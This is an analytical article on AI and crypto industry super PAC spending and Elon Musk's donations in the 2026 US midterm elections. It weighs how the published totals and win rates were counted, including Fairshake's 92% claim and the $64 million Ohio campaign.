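Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added to the impression of failure when he told Politico at the start of October, a month before the elections, that the industry's spending on the midterms was clearly not working. According to a Russian translation of the interview, ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), he was talking about the industry's reputation, not the election results. He said he understood why people viewed AI so negatively, doubted that political spending would change their minds, and wanted the industry to deal with the problems that worried them. He was also trying to distance OpenAI from the investors behind Leading the Future.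 His comment is useful evidence of how OpenAI wanted people to see it, but not of whether the advertising changed any votes.

Meanwhile, supporters of stricter rules kept raising and spending money. Guardrails Alliance announced $1.65 million in new donations in mid-October and had spent $1.2 million opposing candidates Leading the Future supported. Tomorrow Together, a new super PAC that also favours AI safety, announced $4 million in spending. Public First Action put another $3 million behind Wiener, as Zhou (2026) reported in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*.

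### The 5% finding

The best measure of the retreat is Sledge's analysis in The Intercept on 29 October, which matched the AI super PACs' FEC reports with independent ratings of how close each race was. Only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In the primaries, though, most of the two main networks' $50.7 million had gone to races whose outcome was in doubt, largely because of the fight over Bores.

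The 5% figure is a share of all direct spending in the election cycle, including the primaries, and it is low mainly because the networks spent so little on the general election. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First $1.1 million, together about 14% of their combined total. Bot Mutiny, which summarised the analysis, reports that 31% of Leading the Future's general-election spending went to races that the analytics site FiftyPlusOne considered competitive. That is about $2.3 million. The network therefore favoured safe seats, but much less heavily than readers might infer from the 5% figure.

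All of the $2.3 million supported Graham in South Carolina, and the network spent more on the race in the final days. According to Stan's later figures, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent a total of $4.8 million supporting Graham, and the network spent about $10 million on the general election. If these totals are comparable with The Intercept's, Leading the Future roughly doubled its support for Graham in the last eight days and spent very little elsewhere in that time. Nearly half of its general-election money would then have gone to his competitive race.

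Sledge's figures for Public First are probably also incomplete, because they cover direct spending, which would not normally include money that a group gives to another super PAC. The $3 million for Wiener went through another super PAC, and it was almost three times what Public First had spent directly on the general election by 26 October.

Leading the Future could have spent much more. The Intercept put its network's cash at $34 million, while two weeks earlier Hashim and Irwin had found "over $20m" for the PAC and its affiliates. The two counts may cover different committees or dates, but even the lower figure is more than twice what the network had spent on the general election.

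### The Delaware companies

The Intercept also found that the network's Republican affiliate, American Mission, had reported spending $17.4 million since December 2025 through Summit Ridge Media Group, a new Delaware company. Think Big had spent $21.3 million through another such company, Lantern Production Consultants. The payments covered services as varied as ad production, airtime and consulting, which suggests that the two companies were passing much of the money on to others.

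The Campaign Legal Center, which monitors campaign finance, complained to the FEC about this in May. The group argues that a political committee has to disclose which consultants, pollsters and advertisers it pays, and that the Delaware companies hide those recipients. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal. The FEC did not have enough members to rule, so the question remains unsettled. The public could still see how much the network spent on each candidate.

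Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, thought the contractors might not want their names in the network's filings. If she is right, AI money had become embarrassing for political consultants as well as for candidates. But the payments began in December, long before the network pulled back, and Ports suggested this motive without offering evidence for it. Consultants also have ordinary business reasons to hide their clients and prices from competitors.

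### Fear of hurting allies, or thrift

The network has said little about its strategy. It did not respond to The Intercept, and it declined to comment to The New York Times on Brockman's donation. It came closest to explaining its strategy in July, before the retreat was visible, when a spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that the network's resources would let it "continue building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". That would fit a plan to support future allies in safe seats, though Hunt did not mention safe seats or any limit on spending.

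Critics of the industry think the network feared it would do its allies more harm than good. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, another campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centres and AI systems that nobody had asked for. Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026) quotes a prominent Democratic fundraiser in Silicon Valley saying of the network, "They're trying to hide right now." The fundraiser spoke anonymously and was describing private donor conversations.

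This explanation is plausible, given how Hoyle and others reacted to the network's support. But its main supporters are critics, rivals and an anonymous source, and it does not fit what happened in South Carolina. The race there was close, and Andrews was already attacking Graham over data centres. A network worried chiefly about embarrassing its allies would have had good reason to stay away, but Leading the Future spent more on that race than on any other in the general election.

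A wish to save money better explains the choice of safe seats. Sledge himself suggested that the aim might be "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members can be enough to stop a bill. Fairshake had done the same in 2024. Leading the Future also spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin see this as a departure from the network's original mission, but it makes some sense as a way to gain goodwill from a member who was likely to return to Congress anyway.

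AI super PACs may also have had less reason to spend in November than in the spring. In a primary, a bipartisan network can choose between two Republicans or two Democrats. In a close general election, it has to help one party against the other, and may offend politicians and donors in the party it opposes. Hashim and Irwin think Leading the Future had already alienated some of its donors through partisan moves. The unpopularity of Leading the Future's policies can't explain why Public First also spent little directly on the general election, since Public First wants the stricter AI rules that Hashim and Irwin think voters overwhelmingly favour.

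The network left at least $20 million unspent with control of Congress at stake, probably more because it had lost donors than out of thrift. With no new money coming in, anything it spent in October would be unavailable for 2028, when Hashim and Irwin expect it to return with a more partisan plan. Public hostility may have contributed indirectly by making donors less willing to associate with the network, but the best-documented withdrawal, Brockman's, followed pressure from his own staff.

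Money and new donations made technology super PACs more willing to take risks. Fairshake had far more to spend than Leading the Future, and in Ohio the crypto industry was putting tens of millions of dollars into one of the closest Senate races in the country.

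## Crypto's $64 million campaign in Ohio, and Elon Musk's donations

The crypto industry's largest campaign of 2026 was in Ohio, where two super PACs spent more than $64 million to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but Brown won. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, spent more than $200 million in Texas, mostly to help Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate, who lost. News reports often treated both losses as failures of technology spending, although the crypto companies wanted a particular law and Musk wanted Republicans to keep control of Congress.

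### The Clarity Act

The law was the CLARITY Act, which would have set the first general rules for the crypto sector, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). The GENIUS Act of 2025 covered only stablecoins. Companies and regulators had argued for years about whether most other tokens were securities, like company shares, or commodities, like gold.

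The answer decides which agency is in charge. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) makes companies that issue securities publish detailed information about themselves. Under Biden it treated many tokens as securities and sued exchanges, including Coinbase, for trading them without registering. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) is much smaller and has little power over ordinary commodity trading. The version of the bill that the House passed in July 2025 would have given the CFTC authority over much of the crypto market and limited the SEC's role. Crypto companies would have known which rules applied to them, and many would have avoided oversight by the stricter regulator.

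On 15 September 2026 the CLARITY Act got 49 votes in the Senate, with 50 against. Like most bills, it needed 60 of the 100 votes to move forward. Every Democrat and four Republicans voted no, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*. Those four Republicans would have brought the total to only 53, so the industry also needed at least seven Democrats.

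This makes Ohio a strange place to spend $64 million if the aim was only to pass the bill. Jon Husted, the Republican candidate, already held the seat, so keeping him in the Senate would not have added a vote. Ohio's governor had appointed him in January 2025 to replace JD Vance, who had become vice president.

The campaign makes more sense as an attempt to avoid further losses. A Democratic win in Ohio would probably deprive the industry of a friendly vote and could help Democrats take over the committees that write financial laws. Fairshake also had its reputation to protect. It had taken credit for removing Brown in 2024, and other politicians would fear its money less if he returned to the Senate so soon.

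### Seven weeks in Ohio

Days after the Senate vote, Fairshake announced that it would spend $30 million on the race. The reported total reached $52 million by mid-October and ended above $64 million. The $30 million and $64 million figures are not quite comparable. Gil (2026) explained in *AI and Crypto's Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly* that the final total covers both Fairshake's affiliate Defend American Jobs and the Digital Freedom Fund, a separate super PAC. The Winklevoss brothers, who founded the crypto exchange Gemini, are behind the Digital Freedom Fund.

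The timing looks like a response to the Senate's decision. *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) reports that political strategists saw the race as a major test of crypto's power after that defeat. But Fairshake may well have planned to spend heavily in Ohio anyway. It had been saving money since 2024, and it ran a similar campaign against Brown that year, when there was no failed bill to respond to.

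In 2024 Defend American Jobs reported all of its Ohio spending as support for Bernie Moreno. But this time the crypto PACs also spent $24 million opposing Brown, on top of more than $40 million supporting Husted, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*. Brown made the crypto industry's spending a theme of his campaign.

Lang and Price described Brown's win as decisive. He had lost to Moreno by about 3.6 percentage points in 2024, so any win meant the margin had moved at least that far in his favour. Over the same period, crypto spending on the race rose by about 60%.

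Brown's win in 2026 does not show that the extra money helped him, because other conditions had also changed since his 2024 loss. In 2024 Trump was on the same ballot and carried Ohio by 11 points, though Brown ran well ahead of the rest of his party. In 2026 there was no presidential contest, Democrats were gaining across the country, and Brown had a different opponent. It is therefore as hard to blame crypto for Husted's defeat as it was to credit crypto with Moreno's victory.

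The crypto industry was also only one of several big spenders in the race, accounting for about 18% of the more than $350 million in independent expenditures. The Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, spent $95.6 million, mostly trying to defeat Brown, according to Gil. Musk's America PAC spent $9.7 million opposing him. Brown would have faced these two groups, which spent more than $105 million combined, even if the crypto industry had stayed out, so his win is weak evidence of what voters thought of crypto.

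There is a stronger case that the campaign was a poor use of the industry's money. It took well over a third of the roughly $170 million that crypto PACs spent in the election cycle. It also set the industry against a party whose votes it needed for the CLARITY Act, and Brown now returns to the Senate after two expensive attempts to keep him out. Lang and Price found that the industry's losses led lobbyists to ask whether it had backed the right candidates.

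### How much Musk gave

In the days around the election, journalists put Musk's donations at between $445 million and $474 million. In *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*, Mesa (2026) gave the lower figure as $445.6 million, based on federal filings through 14 October. That total includes money from United States of America Inc., a nonprofit that Musk controls, but Mesa pointed out that it leaves out later donations and money for groups that do not report to the FEC. In *Midterms*, Dina (2026) compared the published totals and found that CNBC and The New York Times had both counted at least $474 million.

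New filings in early December added about $41 million from the last weeks of the campaign. Bloomberg then put Musk's total at $486 million, as quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026), while CNBC put it at $515 million, according to Porter's *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk's Election Failure Revealed* (2026). Each total is the outlet's earlier figure plus the $41 million, so the two still differ by almost $30 million.

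Late donations to federal groups probably do not explain the gap, because the December filings should have closed it. More likely, the higher count includes money given outside the federal system, such as donations to state candidates, who do not report to the FEC. Musk was the largest donor to Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, giving him $5.5 million.

America PAC refunded $20 million to Musk after the election. Neither total seems to reflect this, so he probably spent about $466 million or $495 million net, depending on which total is used.

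By any of these figures, Musk gave far more than the roughly $290 million he spent in 2024. By Mesa's count, he gave nearly three times as much as the next-largest donors, the industrialists Richard and Elizabeth Uihlein. In May 2025, after a costly loss in a Wisconsin court election, he had said he would do "a lot less" political spending.

### Where the money went

Three groups received about 93% of the $445.6 million that Musk had given by mid-October. The amounts below come from Mesa's article.

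| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| America PAC | $216 million | Musk's own super PAC, which concentrated on getting Republicans to vote |
| Senate Leadership Fund | $168 million | Republican candidates for the Senate |
| Congressional Leadership Fund | $30 million | Republican candidates for the House |
| Lone Star Liberty PAC | $10 million | Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas |
| A super PAC in Kentucky | $10 million | Nate Morris, a Republican candidate for the Senate |

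The Senate Leadership Fund received $158 million from Musk and gave the same amount to Texas PAC, a group supporting Paxton. America PAC spent more than $47 million against Paxton's opponent, James Talarico. Together with the donations to Lone Star Liberty PAC and Abbott, this comes to about $220 million, close to the $224 million that CNBC traced to Texas, which was nearly half of Musk's political money.

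After the transfer, only about $10 million of Musk's known donations to the Senate Leadership Fund was left for races outside Texas, so other donors must have paid for most of the $95.6 million the fund spent in Ohio. Gil, who reported that figure, described the fund as "Elon Musk-backed." Musk may still have helped indirectly, if his money for Texas let the fund spend more of its other money elsewhere.

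### Texas

Talarico beat Paxton with roughly 55% of the vote, becoming the first Democrat to win a Senate race in Texas since 1988. Trump had carried the state by more than ten points two years earlier. The Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott the same day.

Paxton was unusually dependent on outside groups. He raised $18 million in the third quarter of 2026, while Talarico raised $64 million. Advertising in the race passed $500 million, of which outside groups supporting Paxton spent about $239 million. Musk seems to have supplied most of that, though some of America PAC's spending probably went to canvassing and other turnout work. The state party relied on America PAC's field campaign to turn out its voters.

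Democrats campaigned against Musk's involvement. By mid-October the press was reporting how much he had given, as in CBS News' *Elon Musk donates over $150 million to Senate GOP group*. In the last days of the race Talarico told voters that Musk was "trying to buy Texas". He also accused Musk of trying to buy a state park, but offered no evidence of a deal trading political support for public land. Hinojosa criticised Musk's donations to Abbott and went to court for records of communications between Abbott's office and Musk.

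It is not clear that any of this decided the Senate race. Mesa reported that Talarico's campaign had not originally planned to campaign against Musk, and that many Texans still admired him as an entrepreneur. Paxton also had problems of his own, including his 2023 impeachment by the Texas House over allegations of corruption, although the state Senate acquitted him.

Abbott lost even though he was a three-term governor who had never faced impeachment and received only a small fraction of the money that Musk spent helping Paxton. His defeat suggests that neither Paxton's record nor the size of Musk's spending on the Senate race can fully explain the Democrats' success in Texas. It does not rule out a backlash against Musk, because Hinojosa had attacked Abbott over Musk too.

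### How Musk's candidates did

The day after the election, *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that Musk had spent money on 21 races outside Texas and won only one. The article gave no source, and the claim appears to be wrong, or at least badly out of date. Larger counts from the same week found more races and more wins, although the results were still terrible for Musk.

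CNBC found that America PAC had spent nearly $87 million on 44 federal races. By the morning after the vote, Republicans had lost 29 of them and won three, with 12 undecided. Semblen's *Musk's Midterm Spending and Democratic Election Wins* relayed a later Reuters count, which also covered 44 candidates. Of the 37 House candidates, three had won and 33 had lost, with one race undecided. Of the seven Senate candidates, six had lost, and the Alaska race was undecided. They had won three of the 42 decided races, or about 7%. Steinhorn's figure may have come from an early count, when news organisations had called fewer races.

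Musk's record looks much better in a BBC count, which Porter cited a month later. In that count, 44 of the 106 candidates he backed had lost, so more than half had apparently won. The BBC's longer list probably includes candidates who received ordinary capped donations from Musk, many of them in safe seats.

The results look worse when measured by money instead of by candidates. By CNBC's figures, 93% of America PAC's spending on particular races went to ones that Republicans lost. Wired, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Set $400 Million of Elon Musk's Money On Fire* (2026), also traced Musk's money through other groups and found that more than 99% of the traceable money in decided races went to races he lost. Texas dominates any such calculation.

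These counts leave out much of Musk's money. He had given America PAC $216 million by mid-October, but the PAC reported spending only $87 million for or against particular federal candidates. *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk's political influence* (Cameron, 2026) described the $216 million as money for field operations and turnout campaigns. Such work can help every Republican on the ballot, including some who won, and is hard to assign to a single race.

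Musk's win rate also looks bad partly because he put most of his money where it might have mattered, into seats that Republicans were in danger of losing. When one party has a good year, it tends to win many such seats at once, so his 39 known losses are not 39 separate tests of whether his money worked.

At The New York Times' DealBook Summit on 19 November, Musk said he felt "pretty foolish" about having spent so much for so little, but added that "maybe it would have been much worse without that". The election results do not show how Republicans would have done without his spending.

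### Why Musk's money is different

ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026) reported on 12 October that Musk had given more than $276 million since July to try to save the Republican majorities in the House and Senate. Nearly any Republican in a close race could serve that purpose, regardless of the candidate's views on technology.

An industry that wants a particular rule has to be more selective. It can support friendly candidates in both parties, as the Fairshake network did in 2026 when it backed 19 Republicans and 13 Democrats for the House. The two kinds of spending conflicted in Kentucky's Republican Senate primary, where Musk gave $10 million to the group supporting Morris, while crypto PACs spent nearly $8 million on Andy Barr, who won the nomination and then the seat.

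The distinction is not perfect, because Musk had business reasons to care who won, though these concerned control of Congress more than any one bill. His companies do billions of dollars' worth of business with the federal government, as Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk's $445 million political gamble backfires as Democrats win big* (2026) noted, and Democrats were preparing to examine them. A Republican Congress would have been much less likely to investigate. Shares in Tesla and SpaceX fell by nearly 4% the day after the vote while the wider market rose, which suggests investors also thought the result was bad for him.

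Crypto's spending was more partisan than in 2024, when crypto PACs divided their supportive spending much more evenly between the parties. The Fairshake network spent about $75 million supporting Republicans, about $30 million supporting Democrats and roughly $36 million opposing Democrats, according to Grigera Naón. Some of the $36 million went into Democratic primaries, where it could only help other Democrats. But in Ohio the industry, like Musk, was trying to hold a Republican seat.

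Any total for "Big Tech" depends heavily on whether it includes Musk. His contribution to the Texas races alone was almost as large as the roughly $250 million that all the crypto and AI super PACs spent. White's tracker also estimated that crypto and AI companies and their employees had given more than $506 million to political committees, but Gil, who reported the figure, did not say whether it included Musk.

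The $506 million total almost certainly excludes Musk's roughly $470 million. If it included his money, everyone else in the two industries would have given only about $36 million, but Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz alone gave $116.4 million. Adding Musk's donations would bring the total to about $1 billion, nearly half of it from him.

Musk arguably belongs in the total because he controls the company behind the AI chatbot Grok. But a total that covers every rich technology executive would also have to include LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who spent $16.5 million supporting Talarico. It would then count money on both sides of the Texas race, and Talarico's victory would be a success for one technology billionaire as well as a defeat for another.

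## The results of 3 November and how the losses were counted

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate on 3 November, and most of the candidates whom crypto and AI super PACs supported in close races lost. The next day, Gizmodo published an article by Gil under the headline that the two industries' spending had "backfired spectacularly". The article took its main figures from Tech Influence Watch, which found that crypto and AI super PACs had spent $112 million on the general election. Based on results as of Wednesday morning, $74.7 million of that, or 67%, had gone to supporting losers or opposing winners.

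All of Gil's examples are Senate races. Candidates backed by the industries' super PACs lost in Ohio, South Carolina, Maine and Michigan, and Ken Paxton lost in Texas despite Musk's donations. The article also mentions successes in Nebraska, where a Republican ally of the crypto industry kept his seat, and in several less competitive races.

Gil says little about why the other candidates lost. The article describes a "massive blue wave" and ends with the thought that money can't buy every election. But spending backfired only if it left the industries worse off than if they had kept their money, and the losses alone can't show that. Gil would have needed polls, or a comparison with similar races where the industries spent nothing. The article has neither, which is understandable for a short news story written within a day of the vote.

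In some of these races, the industries' money was too small a part of the total to have mattered much. Alliance for a Better Future, an AI super PAC, spent just over $800,000 supporting Senator Susan Collins in Maine. The Senate Leadership Fund, the Republican super PAC, spent $38.6 million on the same race, almost 50 times as much. In Michigan, crypto and AI groups spent about $1.9 million supporting Mike Rogers, and the Senate Leadership Fund spent $47 million. Both Republicans lost, and probably would have lost without the industries' money too.

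### Race by race

White published a longer list the same morning, covering the races that the Cook Political Report, an independent forecaster, rated as competitive. News organisations had called twelve of them. The side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine and won two, and White classed North Carolina's 1st District as mixed because AI groups had spent on both sides.

Four more races were still too close to call: Michigan's 4th District, California's 34th, Montana's 1st and Arizona's 1st. The Associated Press called the Michigan race that afternoon for Sean McCann, a Democrat (Epperson, 2026, *McCann ousts eight-term Rep. Bill Huizenga in southwest Michigan*). Republicans had long held the district (Dwyer, 2026, *Sean McCann defeats incumbent Congressman Bill Huizenga in 4th District*). The other three races involved a few million dollars of industry money at most, so they could not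 change the overall result of that spending.

The table adds Michigan's 4th District to White's twelve races. Some of the sums include money that the groups spent in the primaries.

| Race | Crypto and AI super PAC money | Side backed | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, Senate | $64 million (crypto) | Jon Husted, Republican | Sherrod Brown, Democrat |
| Nebraska, Senate | $13.5 million (crypto) | Pete Ricketts, Republican | Pete Ricketts |
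| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million (AI) | Darline Graham, Republican | Annie Andrews, Democrat |
| Michigan, Senate | $1.9 million (both) | Mike Rogers, Republican | Abdul El-Sayed, Democrat |
| Texas, Senate | $1.4 million (crypto) | Ken Paxton, Republican | James Talarico, Democrat |
| Iowa, Senate | $871,000 (both) | Ashley Hinson, Republican | Josh Turek, Democrat |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 (AI) | Susan Collins, Republican | Troy Jackson, Democrat |
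| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 (AI) | Roger Marshall, Republican | Adam Hamilton, Democrat |
| Wisconsin, 1st District | $1.9 million (crypto) | Bryan Steil, Republican | Mitchell Berman, Democrat |
| Michigan, 4th District | About $1.7 million (crypto) | Bill Huizenga, Republican | Sean McCann, Democrat |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $1.2 million (both) | Rhett Marques, Republican | Shomari Figures, Democrat |
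| Colorado, 8th District | $1.6 million (AI) | Manny Rutinel, Democrat | Manny Rutinel |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, and $612,000 against (both AI) | Split | Don Davis, Democrat |

The figure for Michigan's 4th District is an estimate. In the analysis of 13 November, White put the Fairshake network's losses on Husted, Huizenga and Steil at $58.6 million. This is less than the $64 million spent in Ohio alone because the Ohio figure includes the Winklevoss brothers' Digital Freedom Fund, which is not part of the network. Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026) quotes Politico as saying that the industry spent $55 million to stop Brown, which is probably Fairshake's share. That leaves $3.6 million for the two House races, of which $1.9 million went to Wisconsin and so about $1.7 million to Michigan.

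Twelve of the thirteen Republicans in these races lost. A group that backed the Republican every time, for reasons unconnected with technology, would have done about as badly as the crypto industry did. The groups that opposed Republicans in Colorado and North Carolina both got the result they wanted. It is therefore very hard to find any effect of the industries' money in this list, good or bad, that is distinct from the Democrats' general success.

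The crypto industry had protected itself better against this in 2024, when it spent about $10 million each on two Democratic Senate candidates, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona. Both won. In 2026, all of its expensive general-election campaigns depended on a Republican winning. It spent no more than about $1 million helping any Democrat in a general election, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). The three it spent that much on, Janelle Bynum, Steven Horsford and Derek Tran, were House incumbents in safe or likely seats.

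Ohio also heavily affects any total measured in dollars. White's *Election results* records $92.4 million of spending in the 16 competitive general-election races, about 70% of it in Ohio. In the table's other races, the groups spent slightly more on winners than on losers, but only because of Nebraska. Excluding both states, they spent nearly seven times as much on losers as on winners.

### Nebraska

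Nebraska was the crypto industry's only win in a competitive general election. Ricketts, the Republican incumbent, faced an unexpectedly strong challenge from Dan Osborn, an independent and former union leader. According to Citation Needed, crypto groups in the Fairshake network spent $13,476,276 opposing Osborn. Fairshake's spokesman, Geoff Vetter, called the network the biggest spender in the race.

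Ricketts was valuable to the industry as a member of the Senate Banking Committee, and he had voted for the CLARITY Act in September. White notes that Osborn had also spoken positively of crypto, but Fairshake seems to have preferred a committee member with a reliable voting record to a newcomer who might have turned out to be friendly. Ricketts's defeat would have deprived the industry of an ally without sending another critic like Brown to the Senate.

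Fellowship, another crypto PAC, had already spent $350,000 to help Ricketts in the Republican primary, and Public First had spent $263,000. Public First and the crypto groups had little reason to back the same candidate, except that Ricketts was likely to return to the Senate.

Vetter told Lang and Price that the network was proud to have helped Ricketts "weather the waves of a hard-fought cycle". This is plausible, since $13.5 million is a lot in a state with a small population, and Ricketts won on a night when many Republican senators lost. But he was an incumbent in a state that usually elects Republicans, and might have won anyway. If his win is enough to show that Fairshake's money worked, then by the same reasoning the money failed in Ohio, where the network spent about four times as much and lost.

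### Why the totals differ

Published totals for the two industries range from about $112 million to more than $500 million, mostly because they include different things.

The largest figure, $506 million, covers donations from people and companies to political committees of every kind. According to Tech Influence Watch's *Frequently asked questions*, it includes ordinary gifts to parties and campaigns, even when the recipient has no particular connection with crypto or AI. White counts companies with large interests in either industry, along with executives, senior employees and major investors whose donations seem connected to their work. This involves some judgement, so another researcher could reasonably reach a different total. The tracker leaves out most state-level spending, and money from nonprofits that do not report to the FEC.

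Some of these donations had no connection with the industries' super PACs. According to Tech Influence Watch's *Elections*, donors from crypto and AI companies gave $391,600 to Dan Sullivan, a Republican senator from Alaska who lost, but none of the tracked super PACs spent on his race. In North Carolina's Senate race, donors gave similar amounts to the two main candidates, $155,000 to the Republican Michael Whatley and $142,176 to Roy Cooper, the Democrat who won.

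The $250 million total is what the industries' own super PACs spent on federal races. It is about half of the $506 million donated because much of that money went elsewhere and the super PACs kept some of theirs. Crypto PACs spent about $170 million of the $260 million they had available, according to Grigera Naón. Adding the $506 million to the $250 million would count a lot of money twice, once when it was donated and again when a super PAC spent it.

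Gil's finding that two-thirds of the money went to the losing side covers only the $112 million spent on the general election. On election night, White also counted $133.8 million that the super PACs had spent earlier on primaries and runoffs for 88 of the same seats. In those earlier contests, the groups got the result they wanted in 80 of the 88 seats, and 72% of the money went to the winning side.

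Sources define even the $74.7 million of losses in two ways. Gil describes it as the losing part of all general-election spending. White's list of 4 November describes it as the losing part of spending on the twelve competitive races alone, and gives $28.3 million for the winning part. These add up to $103 million, more than the $92.4 million that the groups spent on all 16 competitive races. Gil's description fits the other figures better. A chart in White's list shows about $74 million spent on the losing side of competitive races, and the remaining $700,000 or so probably went to support John Deaton, the pro-crypto Republican in the Massachusetts Senate race, another long shot.

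The two most common totals for crypto spending alone are $154 million, which covers Fairshake and its affiliates, and $170 million, which adds other crypto super PACs such as the Digital Freedom Fund. By these figures, Fairshake and its affiliates accounted for about nine-tenths of the industry's super PAC spending. Lang and Price put the industry's total at roughly $200 million but did not break it down. They may have included donations to candidates and parties.

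Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* found that crypto, AI, Big Tech and online betting companies had spent $294 million, or 57% of the $517 million that corporations in all industries had reported. Unlike White's count, this includes betting, but it probably leaves out personal donations like those of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, because the paper is about corporate money. The $517 million is close to White's $506 million only by coincidence.

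### AI money on both sides

Gil gives two totals for AI super PACs, $72.3 million from Transformer's tracker and almost $79 million from White's. They probably differ because the trackers include slightly different groups. Both totals combine groups with opposite aims, which matters much more than the gap between them.

Transformer divides the AI super PACs into "pro-innovation" groups, which want fewer rules, and "pro-safety" groups, which want more. According to Gil, the pro-innovation groups accounted for nearly $28 million of the $72.3 million. The remaining $44 million or so, 61% of the AI money in the 2026 elections, supported stronger regulation of AI.

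Newsweek's *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports a separate count of a little over $29 million from groups that promote AI, with $18.5 million going to Republicans and $11 million to Democrats. That total is close to Transformer's number and far below the $79 million that appeared in many reports after the vote.

Alex Bores's primary in New York shows how much the combined totals can mislead. Bores, who was known for regulating the technology industry, lost despite $19.2 million in spending to support him, most of it from groups that wanted more regulation. That $19.2 million is about half of the $37.6 million that White records on the losing side of all the primaries. A reader who didn't know this could easily mistake the $37.6 million for evidence that voters had resisted the technology industry. Leading the Future's $8.2 million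 against Bores counts as spending on the winning side, even though the winner, Micah Lasher, had also sponsored New York's AI law.

The same primary distorts the split between the parties. AI super PACs spent $50.2 million to benefit Democrats and $28.8 million to benefit Republicans, according to White. But more than half of the Democratic share was spent on the Democratic primary involving Bores. The money that Leading the Future spent attacking Bores seems to count as help for Democrats, since the Republican share includes only $838,000 of spending against opponents.

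In the general election, the Public First network spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado. You Can Push Back, Chris Larsen's super PAC, had already spent $977,000 supporting Manny Rutinel in the Democratic primary. Rutinel beat Evans, but White warns that other AI super PACs probably would not see this as a shared victory. In North Carolina, Leading the Future helped Laurie Buckhout win the Republican nomination, and Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against Buckhout in November, so one AI group was going to lose whoever won.

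Stan reported that Public First called the overall result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That is fair to the extent that Leading the Future lost its largest general-election race, in South Carolina. But Public First had failures too. It spent $960,000 in the Republican primary on Rhett Marques, who went on to lose in Alabama. A Fortune tally cited by Stan found that most of the Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races had lost. A candidate's party seems to have been a better guide to the result than the AI policy of the groups supporting the candidate.

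AI groups also had far less at stake in November than the crypto industry did. Crypto groups spent around $68 million of the $74.7 million in Gil's article, mostly in Ohio, which leaves roughly $7 million in general-election losses for AI groups.

### Fairshake's 92%

Fairshake described the elections much more positively. A spokesman told Crypto In America, an industry newsletter, that the network had backed the winner in 86 of the 93 races it spent in, or about 92%. White answered on 13 November with an analysis that separated the races by how close they were.

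| Races in which Fairshake spent | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All races, by Fairshake's count | 86 of 93 | 92% |
| Races with a clear or likely favourite on its side | 74 of 74 | 100% |
| Competitive races, including primaries | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| Competitive general elections only | 1 of 4 | 25% |

White's two main groups add up to 84 wins in 92 races, which is one race and two wins short of Fairshake's count. Neither side has explained the difference. White's chart of all crypto spending includes a candidate who won a primary and then left the race, four who won primaries in apparently safe seats and then lost in November, and a few contests that were still undecided. If Fairshake counted one or two of these as wins, the figures would match. The difference hardly affects the win rate, which is 91% by White's own numbers.

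The two sides therefore accept the same results but interpret them differently. Fairshake won 56% of its competitive races, and the 74 favourites it backed lifted its overall win rate to more than 90%. Backing such favourites can be cheap. White found 26 seats where crypto groups had spent about $150,000 per seat, for a total of around $3.9 million, or just over 2% of the industry's super PAC spending. If Fairshake did the spending in most of these seats, they could make up more than a quarter of the races counted in its win rate.

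Primaries also make up most of the 93. The day after the election, Lang and Price reported that Fairshake had won 29 of 34 races, with several still uncalled. Those 34 were probably the races of the 32 House candidates it supported, plus the Senate races in Ohio and Nebraska. Nearly 60 of the races in the later count must therefore have taken place earlier in the year. A candidate who received help in both the primary and the general election may be counted twice.

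The network's choice of races also helped its record. White observed that none of the big PAC networks had backed an underdog. The money for Deaton in Massachusetts came from the Commonwealth Unity Fund, a separate super PAC that crypto donors had set up to support him. The industry had kept his 2024 campaign off Fairshake's record in the same way.

A win rate also doesn't reflect how much each race cost. The network spent more than a third of its money in Ohio, but if Husted had won, Fairshake's rate would have risen only from 92.5% to 93.5%. If Osborn had beaten Ricketts in Nebraska, the rate would have fallen to 91.4%, and the network could still have advertised a success rate above 90% after losing every competitive general election it entered.

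The Texas Tribune reported that 53 of the 58 candidates on whom crypto super PACs spent money in 2024 won seats in Congress. That is 91%, which is probably where Fairshake's earlier claim came from. The network took credit for Brown's defeat that year, and by the end of 2026 Brown was on the way back to the Senate, yet its win rate was almost the same in both elections. This makes the win rate a poor guide to political power.

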